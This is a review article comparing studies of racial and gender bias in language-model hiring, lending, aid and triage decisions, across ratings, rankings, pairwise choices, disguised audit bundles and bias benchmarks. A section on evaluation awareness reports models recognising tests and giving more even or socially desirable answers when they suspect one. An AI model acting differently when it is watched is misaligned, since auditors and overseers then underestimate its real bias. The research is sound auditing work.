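These differences are small. An advantage of 0.09 points amounts to one extra point for every eleven Black claimants, and a penalty of 0.067 places means an Asian claimant drops one place about once every fifteen rankings.

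Lukk concludes that the models favour minorities in ratings and penalise some of them in rankings. That is accurate, but the two largest figures, +0.09 and −0.067, belong to different groups. Black claimants had the largest advantage in the ratings and no detectable disadvantage in the rankings. Only Asian claimants had statistically significant results in opposite directions, so the case for a true reversal depends on them. Their rating advantage is only just significant, with a p-value of about 0.03 that would be borderline after correcting for eight comparisons (three racial groups and gender, in two tasks).

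The order of the names could have contributed to the ranking penalty. In the transparent bundles, Lukk used a simple rotation that put the Asian claimant ahead of the White one in three of the four orders. In the disguised bundles, each group came before every other group equally often. Vohra and Ravikiran recalculated the penalty from Lukk's data and found that it was larger in the disguised bundles (0.075 places) than in the transparent ones (0.050). The rotation is therefore unlikely to be the main cause.

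Ratings and rankings agreed about effects much larger than the racial differences. Among claimants whose need came from something like alcoholism, those who had begun to deal with the problem ranked 1.31 places higher in bundles of five than those who had not, and their ratings were about a quarter of a point higher. The two formats disagreed only about racial differences, which in the rankings were about a twentieth the size of this effect.

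### The same comparison in hiring, lending and triage

In September 2026, Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, none of which Lukk had tested. Of these requests, 29,970 were for the main study, 8,256 for follow-up tests and 2,500 for a rerun of Lukk's own appeals. Here too, the models gave both ratings and rankings of priority, so the question stayed the same.

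Before collecting any data, they chose one main test, which was whether the difference between Black and White job applicants changed between ratings and rankings. The estimated change was 0.01 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.17. They acknowledge that this interval is wide enough to include a reversal of the size Lukk reported. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction either, but the individual ratings are informative:

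| Field | Black applicants' ratings compared with White applicants' (points) |
|---|---|
| Hiring | +0.047 (0.002 to 0.092) |
| Lending | +0.045 (0.016 to 0.074) |
| Triage | +0.003 (−0.015 to 0.021) |

In hiring and lending, the estimates are positive, like Lukk's +0.09, but about half as large. In hiring, four of the five models had a positive estimate. The advantage may also depend on whether the models reason before answering. When the researchers turned reasoning on for two models, the hiring estimate fell from 0.075 to 0.009, though they describe this test as exploratory.

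Vohra and Ravikiran's extended hiring rankings ruled out a penalty of more than 0.052 places for Black applicants, but the lending and triage rankings were less precise and did not settle the question.

For Black applicants, these results are close to what Lukk found, with a small advantage in the ratings and no detectable difference in the rankings, although the paper presents them as showing no reversal. In Lukk's study, the rankings penalized Asian claimants. For Asian job applicants, Vohra and Ravikiran estimate a change between formats of −0.02 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.29 to 0.24. Given the spread of their ratings and ranks, a reversal as large as Lukk's would be about 0.1 standard deviations, well inside that interval. The extra hiring bundles also contained Asian names, but the researchers report only the difference between Black and White applicants from them.

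The two studies also built their disguised bundles differently. In Lukk's, all four claimants had the same type of reason for their need, so their claims had roughly similar merit. Vohra and Ravikiran's bundles mixed applications of four quality levels, so a slight preference changes fewer positions. Their limit of 0.052 places therefore applies to mixed bundles, and the penalty could be larger among evenly matched applicants.

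The rerun of Lukk's appeals was too small to show whether the materials or the models caused the different results. Asian claimants ranked 0.064 places behind White ones, with an interval from −0.173 to 0.044. Black claimants' ratings were 0.193 points higher, with an interval from −0.133 to 0.544. Both estimates are in the same direction as Lukk's, which would happen by chance about one time in four if neither effect existed. The rating interval includes Lukk's result, the hiring result and zero.

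### Choosing between two CVs

Rozado found a different pattern for gender. Language models wrote ten CVs and ten job descriptions for each of 70 professions, and 22 models then chose between two CVs for each job. One CV had a man's name and the other a woman's, and each model chose again after Rozado swapped the names. The models chose the woman in 56.9 per cent of 30,690 valid decisions, and all 22 significantly favoured women. The models also chose women more often in all 70 professions, although the difference for carpenters was not significant.

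The preference tended to be larger in professions where more women work, with a correlation of 0.48. Adding a line stating each candidate's gender raised the women's share to 58.9 per cent. The gap disappeared when Rozado replaced the names with balanced "Candidate A" and "Candidate B" labels, so the names probably caused it.

The models favoured the first CV by 13.5 points above an even split, about twice their 6.9-point preference for women. Of the 22 models, 21 favoured the first CV, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking favoured the second. The neutral labels had a smaller and less consistent effect. Twelve models significantly favoured Candidate A, two favoured Candidate B, and the other eight had no clear preference.

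Rozado then had the models rate the professional qualifications in each CV from 1 to 10. The 2025 preprint reports average ratings of 8.65 for women and 8.61 for men. Rozado calls this difference of 0.09 standard deviations negligible, and argues that comparing two CVs reveals a bias that is not apparent when each is rated separately.

The two results are closer than they look. The figure of 0.09 appears to come from comparing two versions of the same CV, since it matches the reported test statistic for about 30,800 such pairs. If a model always chose the version with the higher rating, and the rating differences followed a bell curve, it would choose the woman's version about 54 per cent of the time. The share would be lower with two different CVs, as in the choice task, because differences in quality would decide more cases. Choosing between CVs therefore seems to have increased an existing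 preference to roughly twice what the ratings imply, or more.

Rozado also reports that no individual model had a significant gap in its ratings, which is hard to reconcile with the pooled result. A test statistic of 16.14 across 22 models implies a value of about 3.4 for a typical model, well above the usual threshold of about 2. If both analyses used the same ratings, some models should have shown a significant gap, even after correction. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the near parity of the averages is safer to cite than the claim about individual models.

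### Benefits and burdens

*Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026), a follow-up report for the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, shows how much the result of a pairwise choice depends on what the model is choosing someone for. Rozado tested 20 models on 24 kinds of decision. In half of them, the person chosen would receive a benefit, such as a promotion or a mortgage, and in the rest a burden, such as a layoff or an eviction.

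The models chose women for benefits 56.4 per cent of the time when the prompt stated each person's gender, and 54.1 per cent when only the name suggested it. The two medical decisions, about a transplant and priority for treatment, showed no significant gender gap. For burdens, the models chose men 51.3 per cent of the time. If they had simply judged women to be the stronger candidates, they should have chosen men for layoffs and evictions about as often as they chose women for promotions. Both halves of the experiment used the same format, so a pairwise choice does not always produce a large gap.

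The position effect changed in a similar way. The first person listed received the benefit 57.2 per cent of the time, but Rozado found little or no position effect for burdens. Race made very little difference. For benefits, the models chose White people slightly less often than others when the prompt stated each person's ethnicity, and about equally often when it gave only names. The report contains no separate ratings, so it can't show whether comparison itself increased the gender gap.

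### Assigning roles to one person or two

Psychologists have argued that people's unspoken biases appear more clearly when they compare two candidates than when they judge one. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to language models in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*. The journal version appeared in 2025 as *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*. In one relative test, GPT-4 wrote short profiles of Julia and Ben, a married couple, and then decided who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. It tended to give Ben the management workshop.

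In the absolute version, GPT-4 wrote a profile of one person and answered yes or no to a single assignment, such as whether Ben should lead a workshop on home life. Bai and colleagues ran this across 21 stereotypes and scored the answers from 0, if GPT-4 never said yes, to 1, if it always did:

| Person's group | Favourable assignment | Unfavourable assignment |
|---|---|---|
| Marginalised | 0.97 | 0.85 |
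| Not marginalised | 0.93 | 0.59 |

The researchers conclude that GPT-4 made fewer biased decisions when it considered one person at a time. It then approved nearly everyone for favourable assignments, but was still much more likely to give unfavourable assignments to people from marginalised groups.

Another difference between the two versions is that GPT-4 could approve both Julia and Ben for the management workshop when it considered them separately, but could choose only one of them in the relative version. The experiment also differs from a counterfactual swap because GPT-4 wrote new profiles each time. Julia's profile might have described someone more interested in weddings, in which case the bias entered before the decision.

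### Who gets the job and who gets more pay

Nghiem, Prindle and colleagues (2024), in *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin*, asked GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B to choose one person for a job from a list of first names. They told the models only that the candidates had similar education and experience. For each of 40 occupations, the researchers repeated the request 400 times with eight names, one for each combination of four racial groups and two genders.

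They then had the models propose a salary for one named candidate at a time, using 560 real biographies with the signs of gender removed, drawn from 28 occupations. The table gives the results for GPT-3.5. The last two columns show the number of occupations in which a group's average salary was significantly below or above that of White men with the same biographies.

| Names | Chosen most often (of 40 occupations) | Lower pay (of 28) | Higher pay (of 28) |
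|---|---|---|---|
| White women | 28 | 19 | 0 |
| White men | 10 | n/a | n/a |
| Black women | 0 | 6 | 9 |
| Black men | 1 | 1 | 16 |
| Hispanic women | 0 | 11 | 5 |
| Hispanic men | 0 | 5 | 7 |
| Asian women | 0 | 13 | 5 |
| Asian men | 1 | 7 | 3 |

White women were the most frequent choice in most occupations but often received lower salary offers than White men. Black men were almost never the most frequent choice, yet GPT-3.5 offered them higher salaries than White men in 16 occupations. Llama 3 had a similar pattern. The salary gaps were small. Where the difference between women and men was significant, it averaged 0.73 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 1.17 per cent for Llama 3.

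The choice and salary tasks differ in format, in question and in how much information they give about the candidate. Nghiem and colleagues also ran the salary task without biographies, so that both tasks contained only a name and an occupation. GPT-3.5 chose White women most often, but it offered White men the highest salaries in all nine occupations where the groups differed significantly. The biographies therefore can't explain the whole contrast between choice and pay. They did affect the racial result, because Black men did better than White men only when the prompt included biographies.

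Gershberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, found a similar contrast without putting two candidates in the same prompt. They told seven models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, to act as hiring managers. They showed the models 120 real résumés under men's and women's names and asked how qualified each candidate was, whether to hire the person, and how much to pay.

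Across all models, women were 14.46 per cent more likely than men to get the job, and they generally received higher ratings for their qualifications. But every model except GPT-4 and Gemini offered women less pay on average. When Gerszberg and colleagues combined all the fields, the pay gap was less than three cents on the dollar. With the basic prompt and ordinary first names, though, the gender gap in hiring was significant in only two of the six models tested.

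This study kept the format the same, so it shows that changing the question can be enough to reverse the gap. This may be because a salary question leads the model to draw on text about actual earnings, where women earn less, while a hiring question asks it to judge merit. Nghiem and colleagues suspect that alignment training explains the contrast in their own results. Neither study tested its explanation.

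### Which comparisons isolate the format

The table shows what each study asked, and what changed besides the number of people in the prompt.

| Study | One person per prompt | Several people per prompt | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lukk | Rate funding priority | Rank by funding priority | Nothing in the question |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | Rate priority | Rank by priority, ties allowed | Nothing in the question |
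| Rozado, on CVs | Rate qualifications | Choose the better candidate for a job | The question |
| Bai and colleagues | Yes or no to one assignment | Divide two assignments between two people | The question |
| Nghiem and colleagues | Propose a salary | Choose whom to hire | The question and, in the main test, the information |
| Gerszberg and colleagues | Rate, decide whether to hire, or propose a salary | None | The question only |

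Only the first two studies directly test whether the format matters. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* adds some evidence, since pairing the tweets made the existing bias larger. Rozado's results also fit this pattern, despite the change of question. The evidence that comparison can strengthen a preference is therefore better than the evidence that it can reverse one.

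### Why the studies disagree

The explanation with the most direct support is that the materials differ. When Nghiem and colleagues added biographies to the salary task, the racial pattern changed even though the models, the question and the format stayed the same. An, Acquaye and colleagues got a similar result when they changed a few words about an applicant's qualifications. Lukk's aid requests and Vohra and Ravikiran's job applications differ from each other far more than that.

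The ban on ties in Lukk's prompt may also matter. Vohra and Ravikiran suggest that it may explain part of the reversal. Instructions about ties can change the answers. When all the requests in a bundle were identical except for race, Lukk's models returned ties only 6.8 per cent of the time, while the models in the later study, which were allowed to, always did. But Lukk's penalty was larger in disguised bundles, where the requests differed and a strict order was less artificial. And none of the prompts in Vohra and Ravikiran's rerun forbade ties, yet the estimated penalty was almost the same as Lukk's, though very imprecise. Settling the matter would require running the same aid bundles with both instructions.

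There is some evidence that the domain matters. The same five models gave Black applicants slightly higher ratings in lending, but Vohra and Ravikiran could rule out an advantage of even 0.03 points in triage. But each field had only 12 base applications, so the difference could come from those particular applications rather than from lending or medicine in general.

The effect of model generation is harder to assess, because Lukk and Vohra and Ravikiran had no models in common. In the older choice tasks, GPT-3.5 strongly favoured White names, whereas the models in Rozado's follow-up did not. This is consistent with the change Gao and colleagues found in yes-or-no decisions after GPT-3.5-turbo. But Nghiem and colleagues supplied only names and Rozado supplied full documents, so the models may not be the only reason the results differ. There is also no good evidence that newer models have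 lost the ranking penalty for Asian claimants, since the rerun produced nearly the same estimate as the original.

Chance could explain much of the apparent conflict between the two studies that changed only the format. The rating advantage Lukk found for Black claimants (0.09 points) and the later estimate for Black job applicants (0.047 points) do not differ significantly. The ranking penalty for Asian claimants is unlikely to be pure chance (p ≈ 0.008), but nobody has yet tested it precisely in another field. A test in hiring would need a little over 900 bundles per model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a penalty of 0.067 places, if the comparison of Asian and White applicants is about as precise as that of Black and White ones. Vohra and Ravikiran have already collected 750 bundles.

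## When the model can tell it is being tested

Four applications that are identical except for the names rarely reach a real employer together. A person reading them would guess that someone was checking for bias, and a language model might too, since its training data probably includes many such tests. If the model then treats the applicants more evenly than it would in ordinary use, the audit will understate its bias.

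Disguised bundles avoid this problem by giving each applicant different content. No single bundle reveals the group effect, but the auditor can recover it from a set of them. Suppose a model would divide $10,000 among four appeals for rent money as $3,000, $2,700, $2,300 and $2,000 based on their content alone, but it gives the White claimant $40 extra and the Black claimant $40 less. If the White claimant has the strongest appeal and the Black claimant the weakest, the White claimant gets $1,080 more than the Black claimant. If they swap appeals, the White claimant gets $920 less. The average of the two differences, $1,080 and −$920, is $80, which is the racial gap. A Graeco-Latin square does the same for four groups at once.

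### Dividing $10,000

Besides ratings and rankings, Lukk gave the 14 models a task of this kind. They had to distribute $10,000 among the claimants in a bundle and return only the amounts. Race bundles had four claimants and gender bundles had two. The table shows the average gaps across models, regardless of which group received more.

| Trait | Type of bundle | Equal splits (median model) | Average gap |
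|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Transparent | 100% | $36 |
| Race | Disguised | 2% | $121 |
| Gender | Transparent | 100% | $25 |
| Gender | Disguised | 28% | $102 |

Grok 4.20 was the main exception and split only about a third of the transparent race bundles equally. At least half of the models had almost no race gap in these bundles, so a few models must account for most of the $36.

Lukk concludes that transparent audits understate the disparities models produce. Even in the disguised audit, the gaps are small, at about 5 per cent of an equal share for race and 2 per cent for gender. The increase over the transparent audit may also exaggerate the effect of the disguise. The gap is exactly zero when a model splits the money equally, but when the appeals differ, the amounts vary for reasons unrelated to race, and an average that ignores direction counts the leftover variation as a gap.

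Each model divided the money in 120 disguised race bundles. If the difference between two groups varied from bundle to bundle with a standard deviation of $1,000, even after balancing the appeals, an unbiased model would have an average gap of about $73 by chance. The disguise clearly ended the equal splits, but it is unclear from these results how much of the extra $85 reflects race.

In the rankings, the small penalty for Asian claimants was larger in disguised bundles, which gives some evidence of the direction of the effect. Ties were much rarer than equal splits of money. The models could easily split money equally, whereas the ranking prompt asked for an order and gave an example without ties. Ties fell from 6.8 per cent of transparent race bundles to 0.06 per cent of disguised ones, and from 13.6 to 2.4 per cent for gender.

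### Protected traits or any irrelevant detail

Lukk argues that the equal splits are a specific response to race and gender. In one set of transparent bundles, five claimants of the same race and gender made the same appeal but gave different causes for their need. The comparison was just as obvious, but the median model split the money equally in only 3 per cent of these bundles. Claimants with an external cause, such as a layoff, received $469 more on average than those whose own choice had caused the problem.

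But the cause of need is relevant. Many people think it should affect who gets help first, and the models' answers followed that view. These bundles show that models will distinguish between claimants in an obvious comparison, but not how they respond to an irrelevant detail that has nothing to do with race or gender.

Vohra and Ravikiran's ties between applications that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood are better evidence, because all four names in those bundles came from the same racial and gender group. The models tied these applications as consistently as they tied those that differed only in race. The simplest explanation for both studies is that models treat applications equally when nothing relevant differs between them.

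This doesn't completely rule out a special response to protected traits. Both kinds of bundle reached 100 per cent, so a stronger tendency towards equality for race could not have appeared in the results. The task and the models also differed from Lukk's. Running the money task with hobbies in place of racial cues would be a more direct test.

### Asking the model what the request was for

Vohra and Ravikiran also tried to measure whether the models recognised the audit. In a new session, they showed each model a request it had already answered and asked for its most likely purpose. The options were routine processing, testing decision quality, testing for fairness or demographic bias, producing synthetic data, and "cannot determine". In a follow-up, the models answered in their own words, and the researchers used a keyword rule to identify answers that described a fairness or bias test.

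The table shows how often models described each kind of request as a fairness test. The "placebo" bundles varied in quality like the disguised ones, but all four names came from the same group.

| Request | Multiple choice | Own words |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent bundle, race varies | 100% | 89% |
| Transparent bundle, hobby or neighbourhood varies | 100% | 89% |
| Disguised bundle | 70% | 2% |
| Placebo bundle | 74% | 5% |
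| Single application | 50% | 0% |

On the multiple-choice question, the models chose "a test of fairness" slightly more often for placebo bundles, which contained no group contrast, than for disguised bundles. Offering that option evidently led models to choose it. An auditor who asked only this question, and only about the disguised bundles, would have concluded that the disguise had failed. The rate for disguised bundles varied widely, from 33 per cent for Qwen3.5-397B to 100 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K3.

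Models identified a fairness test at similar rates in disguised bundles, which include a racial contrast, and placebo bundles, which do not, so the disguise seems to have hidden the contrast. This comparison is more informative than either rate alone, because the exact level of recognition is much less certain. Vohra and Ravikiran treat the open answers as a lower bound and the multiple-choice answers as an upper bound, and they did not independently validate the keyword rule.

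Both questions produced high rates for transparent bundles, but the rates were just as high when only a hobby or neighbourhood varied. Every kind of bundle that the models tied was also a kind they usually called a fairness test, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of recognising a test from the effect of seeing identical content. An explanation that a model gives in a later session also does not show that its original ranking depended on that explanation.

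Models can often distinguish tests from real use outside bias audits as well. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that Needham, Edkins and colleagues tested nine models in 2025 on 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. They measured how likely a model was to give a random test transcript a higher "test" score than a random transcript of real use. Guessing would give 0.5, and the best result was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of models working as agents.

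Li and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2026 with 12 models and new transcripts, and found values from 0.76 to 0.89. Among the models from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest had the highest value. As in the bias audit, the results depended on the question asked. On two sets of work tasks, GPT-5.4 identified a test at most 5 per cent of the time when asked about the motivation for the request, but more than 89 per cent when asked about its origin. These results measure whether a model can recognise a test when asked, not whether it looks for signs of a test or acts on them.

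### When test-like wording changes the answers

Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, looked for changes in behaviour instead. (This is not the Gao whose team compared 14 models on hiring decisions.) Gao and Kreiss gave six open-weight models short prompts about a person with a physical attribute, such as a moustache or long hair, and measured the probability of "he", "she" and "they". Some versions added an explicit instruction, some mentioned gender, and some did both.

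For most models, these changes shifted about half of the total probability from one pronoun to another. "They" became more likely and "he" less likely, while the effect on "she" varied between models. Mentioning gender usually had a larger effect than adding an instruction. Making gender more prominent in two published bias tests changed the measured bias and sometimes reversed it.

The study provides good evidence that test-like wording can change a bias measurement, but weaker evidence that models recognise tests. Asking which "gendered pronoun" comes to mind differs from asking which word does, so some change is unsurprising. Gao and Kreiss decline to infer that the models were aware of a test. If bias tests in the training data tend to come with gender-neutral answers, a model can learn to give them in similar contexts without representing the purpose of the prompt.

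A more direct experiment is to tell the model that it is being tested. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) did this in a task unrelated to race or gender. It asked models for estimates, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user would donate to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. Most models' estimates leaned towards the side that helped the good cause.

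Adding a sentence to tell models that the prompt was an evaluation of their behaviour greatly reduced this bias in almost all of them and nearly eliminated it in Claude Opus 4.7. This shows that information about a test can change how biased an answer is, although the sentence may also have worked as a warning to be careful. Neither Lukk nor Vohra and Ravikiran added such a sentence to their disguised bundles. Doing so would test whether it also reduces differences between groups.

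### Why models treat identical applicants equally

Lukk discusses three possible reasons for the equal splits. Models may recognise an audit and give the socially desirable answer. They may have learned to respond evenly to prompts that resemble bias tests, whether or not they recognise the purpose. Or they may give equal amounts because identical claims deserve equal amounts.

Older evidence for the first explanation comes from personality tests. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024) reports that GPT-4, Claude 3 and other models gave answers that made them look better. The researchers varied the number of questions and concluded that the models could infer when someone was evaluating them. But the form of the prompt can also change a model's answers. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) raises the same problem for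 attempts to detect inside a model whether it recognizes a test. In Llama-3.1-8B, signals that seemed to distinguish tests from ordinary use could instead reflect the layout of the prompts.

A model can also favour one group even when it recognises that it is comparing groups. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2026) asked ten open-weight models either questions about one group at a time or to choose between two groups, with no information that justified a preference. The forced choices generally revealed more bias, even though the comparison was obvious. In one test about who should receive an advantage, Llama 3.1 70B chose women about 89 per cent of the time, and still did so about 86 per cent of the time when the prompt asked for a random answer.

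The same model chose "Prefer not to answer" 92 per cent of the time when that option was available. A model can therefore give equal or neutral responses when the prompt allows them and still show a strong preference when it doesn't. This result and the dialect results in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* count against the idea that an obvious comparison is enough to suppress bias, though the questions were less realistic than a hiring decision.

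Auditors can look for a learned habit of equal treatment by testing cases where equal treatment is wrong. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the United States military draft, which applies to men but not women. A model makes a factual error if it treats the sexes alike when answering a question about that law.

*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used value-based questions from the same benchmark. One asks whether there should be an effort to increase the number of Black Americans or White Americans among university teachers, or neither. The benchmark's answer is Black Americans, because they are underrepresented there. The researchers argue that models often default to equal treatment because it is easier than deciding whether a group difference matters. In six of the seven models whose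 internal activity they examined, the signals associated with equal treatment were stronger in more than 70 per cent of cases.

This supports the idea of a learned default, with two reservations. People disagree about affirmative action, so an equal answer to the question about teachers is not clearly a mistake. The default also depends on the wording. When first asked, as a separate question, whether different treatment was justified, Llama 3 8B answered yes in at least 98.9 per cent of cases on every part of the benchmark, although yes was correct in only half.

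Lukk objects to the third explanation, arguing that a principle of equal treatment should not depend on how obvious the comparison is. The objection is weaker than it looks, because disguising a bundle also changes the correct answer. A teacher who does not suspect a test will probably still give two identical essays the same mark, whatever names are on them. If the essays differ, the same teacher has to judge which is better, and a name may influence that judgement.

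Equal treatment of identical claims is therefore the simplest explanation, and it also accounts for the ties between applicants with different hobbies. Other explanations remain possible, since developers may have trained models to answer with an equal split. Lukk suggests distinguishing between these possibilities by studying a model whose training data and alignment process are public, such as OLMo. Whatever its cause, an equal split provides little information about how names affect a choice between applications that differ.

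## Whether results carry over to other tests and to real use

An employer choosing between models might buy the one with the lowest score on a published bias test. That makes sense only if other tests would rank the models in roughly the same order and the scores help predict how each model would treat real applicants.

### Ten tests of the same ten models

Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, rebuilt ten tests of workplace gender bias and ran them on ten models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Mistral Large. One test, Discrim-Eval, is a counterfactual swap with yes-or-no decisions. Another, which they wrote themselves, is the smallest possible ranking probe, in which the model must hire one of two equal candidates. They converted all the results to a common scale, on which a positive score means the model favoured men or followed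 a stereotype and a negative score means it favoured women.

On two well-known tests, BBQ and BiasAsker, nearly all the answers were neutral. Guey and colleagues report that the other eight tests all detected bias, because their 95 per cent intervals excluded zero. That criterion is too easy to meet, since the researchers averaged the size of each model's score and ignored its sign, which gives a result above zero even if the scores are pure noise. Discrim-Eval met this criterion with an average size of 0.04, but its signed scores averaged 0.00, and its direction was no more stable than chance when the researchers resampled the questions.

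Five tests provide firmer evidence because their average scores were well away from zero and kept the same direction in at least 95 per cent of resamples.

| Test | What the model has to do | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Marked Personas | Write a portrait of a person | +0.57 |
| WinoBias | Work out whom a pronoun refers to | +0.27 |
| OpinionQA | Rate its agreement with opinions about work | +0.19 |
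| Hiring choice | Pick one of two equal candidates | −0.37 |
| BiasLab | Agree or disagree with mirrored statements | −0.38 |

The models followed stereotypes when they wrote freely or interpreted a pronoun, but favoured women when they had to choose a person. Their score of −0.37 on that choice means they picked the woman about 68 per cent of the time. Rozado also found that models favoured women when choosing between two CVs. When Guey and colleagues repeated the hiring choice with social class instead of gender, the models picked the working-class candidate in 273 of 278 decisions, but the portraits still leaned slightly towards the stereotype.

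### Why the rankings disagree

To find out whether the tests agreed on which models were most biased, the researchers used Kendall's W:

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

where m is the number of tests and n is the number of models. To get S, they added up each model's ranks across the tests, subtracted the average total, squared the differences and summed them. Eight tests ranked nine models, because Claude Sonnet 4 refused to make the hiring choice. The average total was therefore 8 × 5 = 40. If all the tests had agreed, the totals would have run from 8 to 72, and W would have been 1.

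W was 0.07, meaning that the totals typically fell within five or six of 40. Random rankings would average 0.12 and would reach at least 0.07 in 83 per cent of cases (p = 0.83). With so few models, W had to exceed 0.23 to be significant, so the result rules out strong agreement but not weak agreement. The tests diverged widely on Mistral Large, which had the most stereotyped portraits and pronouns of all the models but chose men and women equally often in the hiring test.

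Part of the disagreement comes from ranking models by the size of their bias, not its direction. A model that leans further towards women than the others will look less biased on pronouns, where the average model favours men, and more biased in hiring, where the average model favours women. In the published scores, the rank correlation between the pronoun and hiring tests is about −0.6 when only size counts and about +0.5 when direction counts, although nine models are too few to distinguish either figure from chance. Across all eight tests, ranking by direction raises W to 0.21 (p = 0.09). The tests may therefore give slightly similar rankings of how far models lean towards women, even though they differ on which model is most biased.

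The tests were also unreliable. Guey and colleagues split each test's questions into two halves, scored the models on both and calculated the correlation r between the halves. They then adjusted r for the full test length with the Spearman–Brown formula, 2r / (1 + r). Reliability was 0.57 for the pronoun test, 0.56 for the hiring choice, 0.39 for Marked Personas, 0.11 for BiasLab and 0.04 for OpinionQA. The other three tests had negative values, which means they gave no usable signal.

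Two unreliable tests cannot agree closely even if they measure exactly the same thing:

expected correlation = true correlation × √(r₁ × r₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the two reliabilities. For Marked Personas and BiasLab, the highest correlation to expect is √(0.39 × 0.11), or about 0.21.

Reliability was low partly because each test had only 12 to 40 questions. The researchers estimate that reaching a reliability of 0.8 would take 38 questions instead of 12 for the hiring choice, 248 instead of 40 for Marked Personas, and about 1,000 instead of 32 for BiasLab. These estimates are rough because the measured reliabilities are very uncertain.

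Guey and colleagues also attribute the low reliability to the leading models, which may be too similar for any one test to rank. To check this, they added six older or smaller models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B. Reliability rose to 0.71 for Marked Personas, 0.22 for BiasLab and 0.13 for OpinionQA. Agreement between tests remained low, with a W of 0.13 for all 16 models and 0.11 for the six weaker ones alone. Guey and colleagues take this as evidence that the tests measure different things.

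The check is limited because most of the reliabilities were still low and the researchers did not run the two most reliable tests on the weaker models. The portraits and the hiring choices went in opposite directions, which is better evidence for the same conclusion. The researchers found no agreement on social class either. On age, W reached 0.32 (p = 0.012), but the result was no longer significant when they left out the tests that hardly varied between models. They did not test race because leading models answer the direct questions about it neutrally.

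### Changing the wording or the task

Gan and colleagues tested eight models on statements about stereotypes and found that the models ranked in nearly the same order when only the wording changed. Across five equivalent versions of a question, 17.1 per cent of the answers changed at least once. Some of this was random, since answers changed in 6.3 per cent of cases across three identical requests, compared with 10.5 per cent across three different wordings. The choice of wording moved a model's overall score by 5 to 14 percentage points. Compared with the ranking from all five wordings together, four of the wordings each reversed at most one of the 28 pairs of models, and the fifth reversed four.

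Changing the task affected the rankings more than small changes in wording did. When the researchers turned the same 200 statements into four kinds of task, modelled on published bias tests, 9 of the 28 pairs of models changed order at least once. The evidence was strong for five of the nine reversals, with confidence intervals on opposite sides of zero. Reviewers found serious faults in 17 of the 200 converted items they checked, but all nine reversals remained after the researchers removed those items. The study did not involve hiring decisions, so its percentages don't transfer to résumés. But it suggests that a buyer can rely on a ranking of models more when the wording changes slightly than when the kind of test changes.

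### Prompts closer to an employer's

Many audits give the model little more than an application and a short instruction. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether a fair result holds when the prompt is more realistic. They used résumés for IT jobs, varying the names to suggest Black or White and male or female applicants, and included one of four instructions not to discriminate in every prompt.

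With a plain prompt, the racial gap in interview rates was at most about two percentage points in four open-weight models. The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With Meta's details, the gap in Mistral Small grew from 2 to 11 points, and gaps of 6 to 9 points appeared in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The largest gap in any of the tests was 12 points. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men.

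The gaps were about as large after the researchers deleted the language about diversity from Meta's page, so that language probably isn't the main cause. The extra text may have changed how selective the models were and moved more applicants close to the cut-off, where a name can decide the outcome. The company's name and location are unlikely to explain the gaps on their own, because Gao and colleagues included both in their prompts and found racial gaps of about three points at most. However, they used different models and applicants and did not add instructions against discrimination.

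Even these prompts were only partly realistic, since most had no detailed job description. But they show that an employer can't assume a model will stay fair after someone adds a few paragraphs about the company to the prompt. The safest approach is to audit the exact prompt that will process the applications.

### Real conversations under different names

A company that runs a chatbot can also test it on users' real messages. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2025), in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, took the opening messages of real ChatGPT conversations and had OpenAI's models answer each one again with different user names. ChatGPT could access the user's name in about 15 per cent of chats at the time, mostly because it had stored the name from an earlier conversation.

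GPT-4o then compared pairs of answers, without being told which name had produced which, and judged whether giving one to a woman and the other to a man would reflect a harmful stereotype. Answers vary between runs, so some pairs will match a stereotype by chance. The researchers therefore subtracted the pairs that ran the opposite way:

stereotype score = share of pairs that follow the stereotype − share that reverse it

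One request was for simple projects for "ece", which can mean electrical and computer engineering or early childhood education. ChatGPT suggested engineering projects about 95 per cent of the time when the user was named Anthony, but about half the time when the user was named Ashley. Such cases were rare. Across nine areas, including employment, education and health, the average gender score for GPT-4o-mini was below 1 per cent. Stories produced the highest scores, and GPT-3.5 Turbo produced more stereotypes than the newer models. In a sample of 100,000 chats, the researchers found no significant difference in answer quality by gender or race.

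An auditor who tested only requests like the one about "ece" would greatly overestimate how often users encounter a stereotype. But the low average does not show that the same models would screen applicants fairly, because people mostly used ChatGPT to write their own résumés, not to judge other people's. Even a rare kind of request can matter a great deal to the people it affects.

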